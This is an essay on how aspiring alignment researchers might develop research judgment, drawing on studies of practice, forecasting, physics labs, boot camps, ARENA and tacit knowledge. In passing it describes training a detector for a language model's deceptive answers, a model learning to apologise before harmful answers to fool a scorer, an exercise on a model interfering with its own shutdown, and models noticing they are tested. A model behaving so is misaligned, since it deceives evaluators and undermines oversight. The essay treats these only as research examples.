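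This replication is better designed than the original, but it doesn't show that practice stops mattering at the top. The Cleveland groups were small, and the best violinists had not entered significantly more competitions than the good ones, whereas in Berlin they clearly had. The top two groups in Cleveland may therefore have been closer in ability. The violinists had also studied with about five teachers each, so their solitary practice came after years of instruction. Their results give a newcomer some reason to take independent practice seriously, but they don't show that someone can learn as well without a teacher.

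Ericsson and Harwell excluded studies that compared solo practice with sight-reading, the skill of playing an unfamiliar piece without preparation. Among 16 pianists, hours of deliberate practice did not correlate significantly with sight-reading (0.32), while hours spent accompanying other musicians had a correlation of 0.63. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that practice at one skill can transfer poorly to another, even on the same instrument.

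### When experience makes intuition reliable

Much of research taste consists of quick judgments that a researcher cannot fully explain, and experience does not always improve such judgments. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if people get prompt, accurate feedback and what they learn continues to hold. He called it "wicked" if feedback is missing or misleading, so that experience can teach them the wrong thing. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. The doctor checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he infected them because he didn't wash his hands in between, and each case he caused made him more confident in his judgment.

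Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar view from opposite starting points. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had long documented errors of intuition. They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and people get enough practice and good feedback to learn those cues. An experienced nurse can sense that a newborn has an infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the nurse soon finds out which babies were ill. Someone picking stocks gets plenty of feedback but can learn little from it, since any public information that predicted the price would already have changed it.

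Confidence is a poor guide to which situation a person is in. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. So it makes little sense to ask whether someone has good research intuition in general.

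### Debugging, designing experiments and choosing problems

Debugging comes closest to meeting both conditions. The same mistake tends to produce similar symptoms, and the programmer can often test a suspected cause within minutes. The main difficulty in machine learning is that a network with a mistake in its code may still train, only a little worse than it should, so the programmer may never learn that anything was wrong. Replicating a published result helps with this because the learner knows roughly what number to expect. Someone who has found the causes of 50 discrepancies between their own results and published ones has probably acquired intuition about small models. That intuition will have gaps, because large training runs fail in some ways that small ones don't.

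Designing experiments is harder to classify. There are regularities to learn, such as the ways two groups of examples can differ by accident. Results arrive quickly, but they don't always show whether the design was sound. Suppose a student trains a classifier to detect deceptive answers from a language model's internal activity, and the classifier is right 95% of the time. If the deceptive answers in the data happen to be longer, the classifier may only be detecting length. The student sees a high score either way and may become more confident in a bad method, like the doctor on the typhoid ward.

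The student can make this environment kinder by matching the answers for length, testing the classifier on a new kind of deception, or asking a colleague to look for a simpler explanation before seeing the score. A supervisor could also hide a known flaw in a dataset and see whether the student finds it. These checks take time, and a beginner working alone may not know which ones to try. The number of experiments a person has run is therefore a poor measure of how well they design them.

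Choosing an alignment problem meets neither condition very well. A problem's importance may depend on AI systems that nobody has built yet, and a researcher makes perhaps a few dozen such choices in a career. It can take years to learn whether a choice was good, if the researcher ever does. Citations, job offers and praise from colleagues provide plenty of quicker feedback, but they show what the field currently values. If the field has misjudged what is important, a researcher who learns from this feedback will come to share the field's mistakes and grow more confident in them.

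Some parts of choosing a problem are easier to learn because researchers find out fairly soon whether they were right. Examples are guessing whether a project will produce a usable result within two months, or whether an idea already exists in the literature. Small projects give many chances to practise these judgments. This practice may well make someone better at choosing feasible problems without making them better at recognising important ones.

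### What forecasting tournaments add

Long-term political forecasting looks like another poor environment for learning. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, which showed that people could improve at shorter-term forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers took part in tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency. They gave probabilities for questions such as whether a government would fall by a certain date, and could revise them as news came in.

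The organisers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64, so lower is better. This rewards people for stating their real uncertainty and gives them feedback they can't easily explain away.

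The organisers also randomly assigned some volunteers to a course that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past and to review their earlier mistakes. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that this training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the control group in each of the four years. The gain is modest, but remarkable for so little training. For a forecaster who always gives 55% to the outcome that actually happens, a 10% better score would be equivalent to giving about 57%.

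The organisers chose at random who received the training, so selection is unlikely to explain this gain. The evidence about feedback is weaker. Volunteers in the control group also received scores, so the 6% to 11% gain is what training added to scored practice. People who made more forecasts also tended to be more accurate, but they chose how many to make, and the keenest forecasters may have been better anyway.

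A newcomer to alignment could easily copy the method by writing down a probability before each experiment and scoring it afterwards. Someone who gets a result every two days would have more than a hundred scored predictions within a year, enough to check whether they are right nine times out of ten when they say they are 90% sure. This would train the part of taste that involves predicting results. It would help much less with choosing problems, because the tournament organisers wrote the questions themselves and made sure that each had a clear answer by a fixed date. No one can do that for whether a problem is central to making advanced AI safe. A researcher could instead forecast whether people will still be working on the problem in five years, but this may only make them better at predicting fashions.

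## Physics teaching labs: known answers against open questions

A newcomer who replicates a paper can usually look up the answer, while a forecaster has to wait for events. Replications and most exercises in courses such as the ARENA curriculum for alignment engineers are known-answer projects, meaning the learner or the teacher knows the correct result in advance. In an open-ended project, the learner has to choose the question or the method, and no one supplies the answer. Knowing the answer helps learners notice their mistakes, but it may also teach them to stop thinking as soon as their numbers match it.

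The closest controlled tests of this come from university physics. In a traditional teaching lab, students follow set instructions to confirm something from a lecture. Many arrive believing that this is what experiments are for. *Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab* (Descamps, Jeon et al., 2024) cites a large survey in which 66% of students in first-year courses agreed that the primary purpose of physics experiments is to confirm known results.

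### Comparing, deciding and acting

Holmes, Wieman and Bonn (2015), in *Teaching critical thinking*, tried a different way of running a first-year lab course. They compared about 130 students who took the new version with about 130 who had taken the course a year earlier. Both groups did the same experiments, learned similar methods of data analysis, and performed equally well on tests of physics concepts.

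The new version added a cycle that students repeated. They compared two sets of measurements, or their measurements with a model's prediction. They decided what the comparison meant and acted on it, usually by improving the measurement. One of their tools was an index, calculated by dividing the difference between two values by the uncertainty in that difference. Instructors who use this method tell students that they can't distinguish the values if the index is below 1, that they can if it is above 3, and that anything in between is unclear.

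A pendulum shows how the cycle works. The textbook formula for its period, the time it takes to swing out and back, is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out how far the pendulum swings, so it is accurate only for small swings. The true period is longer by a fraction of roughly θ²/16, where θ is the starting angle in radians. For a pendulum one metre long, starting from 20° rather than 10° adds about 0.011 seconds to a period of 2 seconds.

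Suppose a student's stopwatch readings are uncertain by 0.1 seconds. If the student times one swing at each angle, the index will be about 0.08, and the formula will seem right. Timing 20 swings in one go reduces the uncertainty in each period to 0.005 seconds and raises the index to about 1.6, which is inconclusive. If the student does this four times and averages the results, the index reaches about 3.2, and the formula no longer fits.

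Holmes and Wieman (2018) report in *Introductory physics labs* that students' first measurements usually seem to confirm the formula. The instructors then ask them to reduce their uncertainty. When a difference appears, students have to come up with possible explanations, such as air resistance, a measurement mistake, or a problem with the formula itself, and test them. One student who had expected the two periods to be the same concluded, "I probably shouldn't be doing experiments with bias going in".

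In the 2015 experiment, the instructors at first told students to make these comparisons and gave them marks for acting on them. They gradually withdrew these instructions, and by weeks 16 and 17 both groups had the same instructions. More than half of the students in the new course still proposed or made changes to their methods, which made them 12 times as likely to do so as the control group. The ratio is so large because almost nobody in the control group did this, but a difference of about half the class is still impressive.

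The week 17 experiment used a model too simple to fit good data. More than three quarters of the students in the new course noticed the disagreement, nearly four times the proportion in the control group, and more than half explained it correctly. Few students in either group had noticed a similar problem in week 2, when many in the new course said they wanted better data to get closer to the model. Holmes and colleagues think that repeatedly improving their measurements gave students enough confidence in their own data to question an authority.

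This was not a randomised trial, and something else may have changed between the two years. Students in the new course may also have guessed that the markers still wanted to see improvements. The researchers changed several things at once, and it was unclear which mattered most, according to *Toolboxes and handing students a hammer* (2017), a follow-up study of the same teaching method. The effects are too large to dismiss for these reasons, but they support the teaching method as a whole rather than any one part of it.

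### What lasted into the next year

About a third of the students went on to a second-year physics lab with different instructors and fewer, more complex experiments. Students from the new course changed their methods about as often as before. In one experiment, the instructions hinted that the model might need modifying, so more of the control group noticed the problem than in week 17. But only 10% of the control group gave the correct physical explanation, compared with 40% of students from the new course.

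The change of instructors makes it less likely that students were just doing what a particular marker rewarded. The students who continued were probably keener on physics than those who stopped, but this was true of both groups.

In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the skill transferred over some time but to a very similar subject, since students were still fitting models to measurements in a university physics lab. A similar transfer in alignment would be from replicating results on one small model to running a longer project on another. The result is encouraging for experimental habits, but the researchers didn't test whether the students argued more carefully about problems without measurements, and the index can't be used on such problems.

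### What students learn by confirming a lecture

Traditional labs aim, more modestly, to help students understand the lectures. *Value added or misattributed?* (Holmes, Olsen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they succeed, using nine courses at three very different US institutions. The labs were optional, and students who took them often knew more physics to begin with, so comparing exam scores directly would have been misleading.

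The labs covered only some of the exam topics, so the researchers instead subtracted each student's score on questions unrelated to the lab from their score on lab-related questions. They then compared the average difference for students who took the lab with the average for students who didn't. For example, if lab students scored 75% on lab-related questions and 70% on the rest, while the others scored 68% and 65%, the lab benefit would be 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points.

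The measured benefit was 0.24 points, with a standard error of 0.67. Restricting the analysis to conceptual questions or to midterm exams did not change the result significantly. This method would miss a benefit that spread equally to every topic, though the research on transfer gives little reason to expect such a benefit.

Exam scores don't measure experimental judgment, so this result alone can't show that confirming known answers fails to build it. The likely explanation, that structured labs leave students few decisions to make, is more relevant. Holmes and Wieman interviewed 32 students who were doing summer research and had already taken introductory labs. From structured labs, the students recalled thinking only about how to analyse data and whether they could finish in time. The instructors had made the other decisions when they designed the experiment. In their summer projects the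 students did much more of the thinking, even though their advisers had set the research goals. This suggests that a beginner can practise many research decisions without choosing the question.

*Inquiry-led physics lab courses boost student engagement, finds study* (Physics World, 2020) describes a later experiment at Cornell University that measured behaviour in the lab. Researchers randomly assigned 54 students to labs that reinforced the lectures and 43 to labs that taught experimentation. Both groups attended the same lectures and took the same exams. Students in the experimentation labs were more likely to repeat an experiment to improve it, with or without prompting, and to notice and interpret disagreements with a model. They covered half as many physics topics but did equally well in the exams.

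They also stayed for an average of 118 minutes, compared with 91 in the other labs, so some of the benefit may have come from about 30% more practice. The extra time is hard to separate from the teaching method, because students following a worksheet can leave when they finish it. The observers watched students in their assigned labs, so the comparison is better evidence about what each kind of lab gets students to do than about what they would do elsewhere.

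Broader survey evidence supports the same conclusion. Walsh, Lewandowski and Holmes analysed responses from more than 20,000 students at over 100 institutions and found that labs focused on experimental skills improved critical thinking compared with labs that reinforced lectures.

Selection effects can make a series of courses look better than it is. *Improvement or selection?* describes three required and largely traditional lab courses at the University of Colorado Boulder. Students' views about experimental physics were closer to those of experts at the start of each successive course, with average scores of 18.1, 19.5 and 20.1. But the 61 students the researchers could follow from the first course to the third averaged 21.0 both when they started and when they finished. Students with less expert-like views had mostly stopped taking physics labs. If people on their third alignment project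 do better than people on their first, the reason could likewise be that weaker participants dropped out.

### When the expected answer gets in the way

Expecting a particular answer can also encourage bad habits. In *Confirming what we know*, Stein, Smith and Holmes (2018) read the notes of 107 student groups who did the pendulum experiment in the first session of a course on experimentation. About 30% had recorded at least one questionable practice, such as judging the quality of their data by whether it agreed with the formula. Three groups deliberately inflated their uncertainties, one of them tenfold because it liked how similar the two periods then looked.

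Of the groups with questionable practices, 90% had at some point shown they were trying to confirm the formula. Groups that wanted to confirm it were also less likely to reject it when their own data contradicted it. This is only a correlation, and the notes leave out anything students chose not to write down. The rate differed significantly between two semesters at the same institution, which suggests teaching can change either the behaviour or students' willingness to record it.

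However, an expected answer can be useful and need not stop people from investigating. Descamps and colleagues analysed an episode in which students set out to confirm a result and didn't get it. The students took their data seriously and looked for the source of the discrepancy, developing their own measures and apparatus. One episode can't show how often this happens.

When their result is different, learners who think their task is to reproduce the published number may get rid of the discrepancy without finding out what caused it.

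### Who knows the answer, and who needs it

A project can have an unknown answer without being important. *CURE-like, not cure-all* (Markert, Verostek and colleagues, 2026) separates these two properties. CURE stands for course-based undergraduate research experience, in which a whole class does original research. Supporters often credit two features of these courses. "Discovery" depends on who already knows the answer, and "broad relevance" depends on whether the work matters to researchers outside the classroom.

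Discovery comes in degrees. The table gives the levels that Markert and colleagues distinguish, with possible equivalents in alignment.

| Who knows the answer | Physics lab | Small alignment project |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the class | Checking a formula from a lecture | Running a paper's code to reproduce its main plot |
| Only the teacher | An experiment on a topic the class hasn't reached | Finding a fault that a supervisor has hidden in a dataset |
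| Other scientists, but nobody in the class | Collecting data about objects from home | Trying a variation that another team has already tested |
| Nobody | Publishable research | Checking a finding on a model that nobody has tested |

The researchers tried to vary relevance while keeping discovery about the same. They ran two versions of an introductory lab course over two semesters, with 1,114 students enrolled. In one version, students used ordinary teaching equipment such as springs, pendulums and circuits. In the other, they used tabletop detectors to study muons, particles that reach the ground when cosmic rays strike the atmosphere. Particle physicists had no direct use for the students' results, but the equipment and ideas were close to those of current research. In the second semester, physicists also visited the muon classes to explain the connection to their work.

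Both versions gave students considerable freedom and ended with projects on questions the students chose. The answers were unknown to the students and often to the instructors. Each section's room determined its version, which students didn't know when they enrolled. Only five students switched versions. The study is quasi-experimental because the researchers did not randomly assign individuals, but students had little opportunity to choose their version.

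Surveys at the start and end of the semester measured students' critical thinking about experiments, confidence in their ability, sense of control over their work, sense of belonging, and sense that others recognised them as capable in physics. After adjusting for starting scores and estimating missing answers, Markert and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions on any of the five measures.

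The muon students scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on critical thinking, with a standard error of 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.00, so the data nearly rule out a benefit from relevance on this test. Among students with complete answers, the gap grew to 0.18 and became statistically significant. Among the 120 students majoring in physics and related subjects, it was 0.46, also significant, although the researchers had thought these students were the most likely to benefit from the muon labs.

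These negative results are weak evidence that relevance does harm. The critical-thinking test is about a mass on a spring, which is much closer to the ordinary labs than to muon detectors. The muon students also worked with one type of apparatus all semester, so the versions differed in variety as well as relevance. Up to 40% of final survey answers were missing in one of the groups, and students' grades predicted who didn't respond. The researchers used grades to help estimate the missing answers, but estimates can't fully replace real answers.

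The difference in relevance may also have been too small to matter. Nobody outside the classroom was waiting for the muon results, and the researchers had not yet studied whether students found the work more authentic. Markert and colleagues discuss an earlier study of summer research, which found that original work strengthened students' identity as physicists when their research group valued their contribution. A class of more than 20 students may not provide that kind of recognition.

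Both versions were low-stakes, so the study doesn't compare low-stakes work with work that other people depend on. But it suggests that moving a low-stakes project closer to current research won't by itself make it better training in experimental judgment. Critical-thinking scores rose over the semester in both versions, but every student in the study took a lab, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the teaching.

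The evidence against known answers is stronger, but most of it concerns known answers combined with fixed instructions. In the 2015 experiment, both groups worked on the same problems, and the instructors knew the answers. The groups differed in how much students had to decide for themselves. Holmes and Wieman wrote in a published reply to readers (*Experiences in improving introductory physics labs*, 2018) that it was unclear whether an answer has to be unknown to everyone or only to the students. If it only has to be unknown to the students, beginners can get useful practice from problems that experts solved long ago.

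### The same paper, replicated in two ways

Suppose a paper reports that, after a form of extra training that takes little compute, a small language model gives harmful answers to only 12% of test questions. This is the average of five training runs, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A learner repeats the experiment and gets 21%.

A learner who treats the paper as a recipe may spend an afternoon trying different random seeds and settings until one run gives 13%, then record a successful replication. The learner has practised installing software and running someone else's code, but also picking the result that matches the paper.

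A learner who treats it as an investigation first asks whether 21% could be bad luck. Five runs again average 21%, with the same standard deviation as in the paper. The uncertainty is 3/√5, or about 1.3 points, in each average and about 1.9 points in the difference between the learner's average and the paper's. Dividing the 9-point difference by 1.9 gives an index of 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

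The learner now lists other possible explanations: differences in the training settings, the test questions, or the program that decides which answers count as harmful. The scoring program is the easiest to check because it requires no new training. When the learner rescores the saved answers with the paper's program, the average falls to 13% and the index to about 0.5, so the scoring accounts for nearly all of the gap.

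To find out which program is right, the learner reads the answers the programs disagree on and finds that the paper's program counts any answer that begins with an apology as harmless, even if harmful instructions follow. To test whether this explains the disagreement, the learner deletes the opening apologies and scores the answers again. If the harmful rate rises to about 20%, the extra training partly taught the model to apologise before giving a harmful answer.

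The stakes and the published answer are the same in both cases, but only the investigator had to decide how many runs to do, which explanation to test first and when to doubt the paper. A supervisor could encourage this kind of work by asking at each stage what the learner expects and what else might explain the result, then asking less often as the learner starts to consider these questions unprompted. The investigation might take two weeks, so someone who works this way will replicate far fewer papers.

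Sometimes the numbers will match on the first try, and the learner will have nothing to explain. BlueDot's suggestion of adding a small tweak is useful then, provided the learner predicts the tweak's effect before running it.

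## Short intensive courses: doctoral boot camps and ARENA

Many doctoral programmes in the life sciences try to teach research skills faster through boot camps of two days to two weeks or summer bridge programmes of four to eight weeks. Students tend to enjoy these courses and say they learned a lot. In late 2016 two US science agencies had nearly $28 million in active grants supporting them, but there was little evidence that the courses made anyone a better researcher.

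Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, followed 294 students who started life-science doctorates at 53 US institutions in 2014. Forty-eight attended a boot camp or bridge programme in the summer before or after their first year, and 246 did not. Each student submitted three research proposals or reports that they had written alone, one from before the doctorate and one from the end of each of the first two years. Two biologists scored every piece without knowing who wrote it. They gave up to three points for each of 13 skills, such as framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls and considering other explanations for the data. The researchers also counted publications and surveyed students about their confidence and sense of belonging.

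Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons between the two groups. Only two were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, or four after further adjustments for students' backgrounds, and all favoured the students who had not attended a course. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. If the courses made no difference, chance alone would produce about six significant results (5% of 115), so there is no sign here that the courses helped or harmed students.

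The researchers suggest two reasons. People usually learn more when teaching is spread out, although they often feel they learn more from an intense course. Students also seem to improve little at experimental design and data analysis until they can use the literature well and form testable hypotheses, so a boot camp on design may come too early for them.

### How much of the result survives criticism

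The Carpentries, which runs two-day workshops in coding and data skills for researchers, published a reply to Feldon and colleagues. In *When Do Workshops Work?*, Word accepts that spaced teaching is better but points out that there are often too few instructors to offer it. Word's main criticism is that Feldon and colleagues pooled programmes with different aims. If one course teaches statistics and another helps students settle in, each may achieve its aim even though the average across both shows no benefit.

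The programmes did overlap more than this suggests. Of the 48 students, 26 had training in data analysis, 23 in programming, 22 in experimental design and 21 in academic writing. But pooling the students can still hide a real effect. Suppose the design training raised design scores by half a standard deviation for the 22 students who received it, and the other 26 gained nothing. The average gain across all 48 would be 0.23 standard deviations. With groups of 48 and 246, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(1/48 + 1/246), or 0.16, so the study would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the gain. Adjusting for students' earlier scores would raise that chance somewhat.

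Word also doubts whether the study measured what the courses were meant to achieve. This is a fair complaint about programming, which nearly half of the participants had been taught but which is not among the 13 skills. It is less convincing about confidence and belonging, because the surveys covered both and found no effect on either.

Another objection is that doctoral students receive months of teaching on the same subjects after the course, so classmates who didn't take it may have caught up by the first assessment. A course that gave students a six-month head start could therefore show no effect. The same course might be much more valuable to someone who won't receive later teaching.

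The Carpentries' own evidence is weaker than Feldon's. In a survey of 530 former learners, 77% said they were more confident with the tools and 54% said their analyses had become more reproducible. Self-reports are a reasonable way to measure confidence, but the survey had no comparison group and didn't test reproducibility by rerunning the analyses. Several contributors to the reply, who run short courses themselves, later helped write *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues, 2023). That paper calls Feldon's study the most extensive independent one to date and concedes that short training may be much less effective than people realise.

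The study shows that students' enthusiasm is poor evidence of improvement, and it makes a large, lasting gain in general research skill unlikely, but it doesn't show that short courses fail. Short training has done better when it taught something narrow and the test came soon afterwards, as with the hour of forecasting instruction in the Good Judgment Project. Boot camps for new ear, nose and throat surgeons are another example. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of such courses, finds benefits over periods of less than six months and calls the lasting effects uncertain.

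### One year of research or two

If a few weeks is too short, a longer programme might do more. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* (Vu, Arruda and colleagues, 2026) compared two programmes at California State University, Long Beach. Both paid undergraduates to do research with a faculty mentor and gave them similar support. The two-year programme had 53 students and the one-year programme had 64.

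By the end, the two-year students rated their research skills 0.28 points higher on a six-point scale, after adjustments. They had also given more talks at professional conferences, and 26% had published research, compared with 10% of the one-year students. The programmes did not differ significantly in final grades, awards, entry to graduate school, or how strongly students saw themselves as researchers.

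Much of the gap in publications may come from having an extra year to publish. At the one-year programme's rate, about 19% of students would publish within two years. Students also rated their own skills, without the blind scoring that makes Feldon's study valuable.

The comparison also cannot show what the second year caused, because the university did not assign students to the programmes at random. It chose the one-year students partly because they had already done some research, whereas the two-year students could start with none. The similar outcomes might mean that a second year adds little, or that many of the one-year students had already done something like a first year elsewhere. Vu and colleagues adjusted only roughly for earlier experience, and with 117 students they could easily have missed modest differences.

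### What people build at ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineering Accelerator, is a five-week course in London for people who want to do technical AI safety work. Its curriculum draws on MLAB, a machine learning boot camp that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran twice in 2022. MLAB participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day. According to Redwood's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment*, they built small things from a planned curriculum instead of replicating whole papers because the organisers believed faster feedback would help participants learn faster.

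ARENA kept much of this approach. The table shows the schedule of its course in May and June 2026.

| Week | What participants build | How they find out whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (optional) | Simple networks and the method for training them | Tests that come with the exercises |
| Transformers and interpretability | A transformer, and tools for studying what a model computes | Tests and published results |
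| Reinforcement learning | Agents that learn from rewards, and language models trained on human preferences | Tests, and whether the agent's reward rises |
| Evaluations | Question sets and AI agents for testing language models | Often by their own judgment |
| Capstone | A project of their own | No one has the answer |

Most of the course therefore consists of projects with known answers. Open-ended work mainly starts in the final week, which also includes careers talks and planning, although the 2026 course had a hackathon too. The evaluations week is a partial exception, since a set of questions can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Participants said this week gave them less immediate feedback. Some wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to use baselines and statistical significance. Only one of the 26 chose it as their favourite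 week.

That is a pity, because in this week participants work with the kind of models that frontier teams study. The course gives its quickest feedback on small models and less of it on the work that most resembles the job.

Early in 2026 ARENA released new exercises, many of them guided replications of recent alignment papers. In one, participants diagnose a failed attempt at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. In another, they investigate whether a model that interferes with its own shutdown is misaligned or does so for a more innocent reason, such as confusion. Both exercises require participants to come up with rival explanations and test them, as the better physics labs do.

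### One exercise: coding a small transformer

A transformer first turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector. From each of these it computes three more vectors, a query, a key and a value, and combines them with the formula

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ scores how relevant every token is to every other. The softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is an average of the values using those weights. During training, a mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so that the network can't see the word it is supposed to predict.

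Someone who forgets the mask gets no error message. The network learns to copy the next token, so its loss (its measured error) falls suspiciously low, but it then writes nonsense when generating its own text. Checking the loss before training can reveal other mistakes. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a network that guesses evenly among them should have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. If the first reading is 14, something is wrong. A learner can also load GPT-2's published weights into their own code and see whether it gives the same outputs as the original.

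These are real debugging skills, and they should transfer to other transformers. Frontier-scale work needs a good deal more.

| What the exercise teaches | What frontier-scale work also needs |
|---|---|
| How the parts of a transformer fit together | Finding the relevant part of a huge codebase that many people wrote |
| Running a model on one chip | Splitting a model across many chips and recovering when one fails |
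| Finding bugs by comparison with a correct model | Deciding whether to trust a result when there is nothing to compare it with |
| Changing something and retraining within minutes | Choosing which few expensive runs are worth doing |
| Predicting the next token of ordinary text | Studying models that use tools, work for hours and may notice that they are being tested |

Memory requirements partly explain the second row. Training with a standard method takes roughly 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, an adjustable number in the network. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and needs about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus memory for the text it is processing. The exercise therefore gives no practice in dividing the work among chips. But many safety researchers only test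 existing frontier models and never train one, so the other rows matter more for them.

AI agents can now write this kind of code, and ARENA has changed its advice accordingly. It used to tell people to complete the exercises without an AI coding assistant, but in its notes on the new material it leans towards using AI to move faster and doing by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. This leaves more time for interpreting results, though it is unclear whether people who skip the coding will still recognise the symptoms of a missing mask.

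### What ARENA's figures measure

ARENA received 571 applications for the May 2026 course, and 26 people finished it. They rated their own skills out of 10 before and after.

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Building a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Building an agent with PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Designing an evaluation of a language model | 5.0 | 8.1 |

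Participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all, rather than speed. A course plausibly has this advantage over a list of project ideas, and Feldon's scoring would not have measured it.

Participants probably learned to build these things, since they spent weeks building them with expert help. But the size of the gain is hard to interpret because people's ratings depend on what they compare themselves with. In the same survey before ARENA's previous course, in January, participants rated their ability to build a DQN agent, another reinforcement learning exercise, at 6.1. The May group started at 3.3. ARENA does not think the May group was weaker, and suggests that the group's many doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't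 know. If so, the starting scores partly reflect how modest participants were about their skills.

Students' self-ratings at the end of a course may also be too high. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier study of a two-year research programme in which students' ratings of their own data analysis peaked after the first summer, fell during the following year and then rose again. The students may have overestimated themselves at first. ARENA conducts its final survey on the last day, when such overconfidence would be hardest to detect.

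ARENA tests applicants' coding before admitting them but reports no test of what they can do afterwards. Six of the 26 had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, all from offers made before the course. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about through the course. None of these figures measures the quality of participants' later research.

A simple improvement would be to test participants by having them debug an unfamiliar transformer on the first day and a similar one on the last, then criticise a flawed evaluation with no answer key. To learn whether the course causes better research, ARENA could also fill ten places in each cohort by lottery from 20 applicants it considers equally good, and have experts blindly score a research proposal from all 20 a year later. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would require about 63 people in each group, or six to seven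 cohorts, which would take a little over three years at two courses a year.

TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time alternative for people who can't leave their jobs or families. The research on spacing suggests its participants might remember more of what they learn, but they also have longer to forget their questions between sessions. No one has yet compared the two formats using the same test.

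## Building a laser from published instructions: tacit knowledge and frontier-scale work

ARENA's exercises come with instructions, tests and teachers. Someone outside a frontier team who wants to reproduce its work often has only the published paper. How much they can reproduce depends on how much of the team's knowledge the paper contains. The classic study of this question is about building a laser from published instructions.

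In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which ran on gas at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work at much more than half that pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another within days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins describes how seven British laboratories tried to copy it.

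Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had seen unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Asking people who had never built one didn't help, and Collins heard of two attempts that failed even though the people asked had all the details.

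The copiers often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. It found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In another case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer (how strongly it resists changes in current), which people had thought insignificant. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of previous experience.

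Secrecy caused some of the trouble. Scientists who felt they were competing would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could miss important information. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Collins chose a new experimental technique because it would show the problem clearly, so his case is not typical of science. He also didn't claim that copying from print is impossible, since a good laboratory might reinvent the device. His remark that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its existing expertise is directly relevant to newcomers. Existing skill reduced how much contact a laboratory needed with people who had a working laser, but did not replace that contact.

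### What the builders could have written down

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls that he had not heard of the idea until a referee told him it was his subject, and he defends a later distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they are keeping a secret or don't realise that others need to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, which scientists could in principle describe. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a community, such as a master baker's sense of when a loaf is good enough. Collins sees no way to write this down in the foreseeable future.

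He now thinks that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. That makes the story less discouraging, because a better paper could have told readers about the transformer, but its authors would first have had to discover that it mattered.

A later case shows what people learn by watching. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an extraordinarily long time after being set ringing, but Western laboratories could not reproduce the result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Glasgow team succeeded in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Russian physicist.

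The visitor hung the crystal on very short lengths of fine silk, which he sometimes greased by running it behind his ear. The Russians had mentioned grease in a book, but there are no words for exactly how much to use. The Glasgow team thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a result after a morning of similar readings, whereas their visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

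Collins suggests that papers report how hard an experiment was, including how many attempts the first success took and how many it takes now. Alignment researchers could easily do the same. If it took two months and 60 training settings to get a method working, a newcomer who has failed with five settings should probably keep going.

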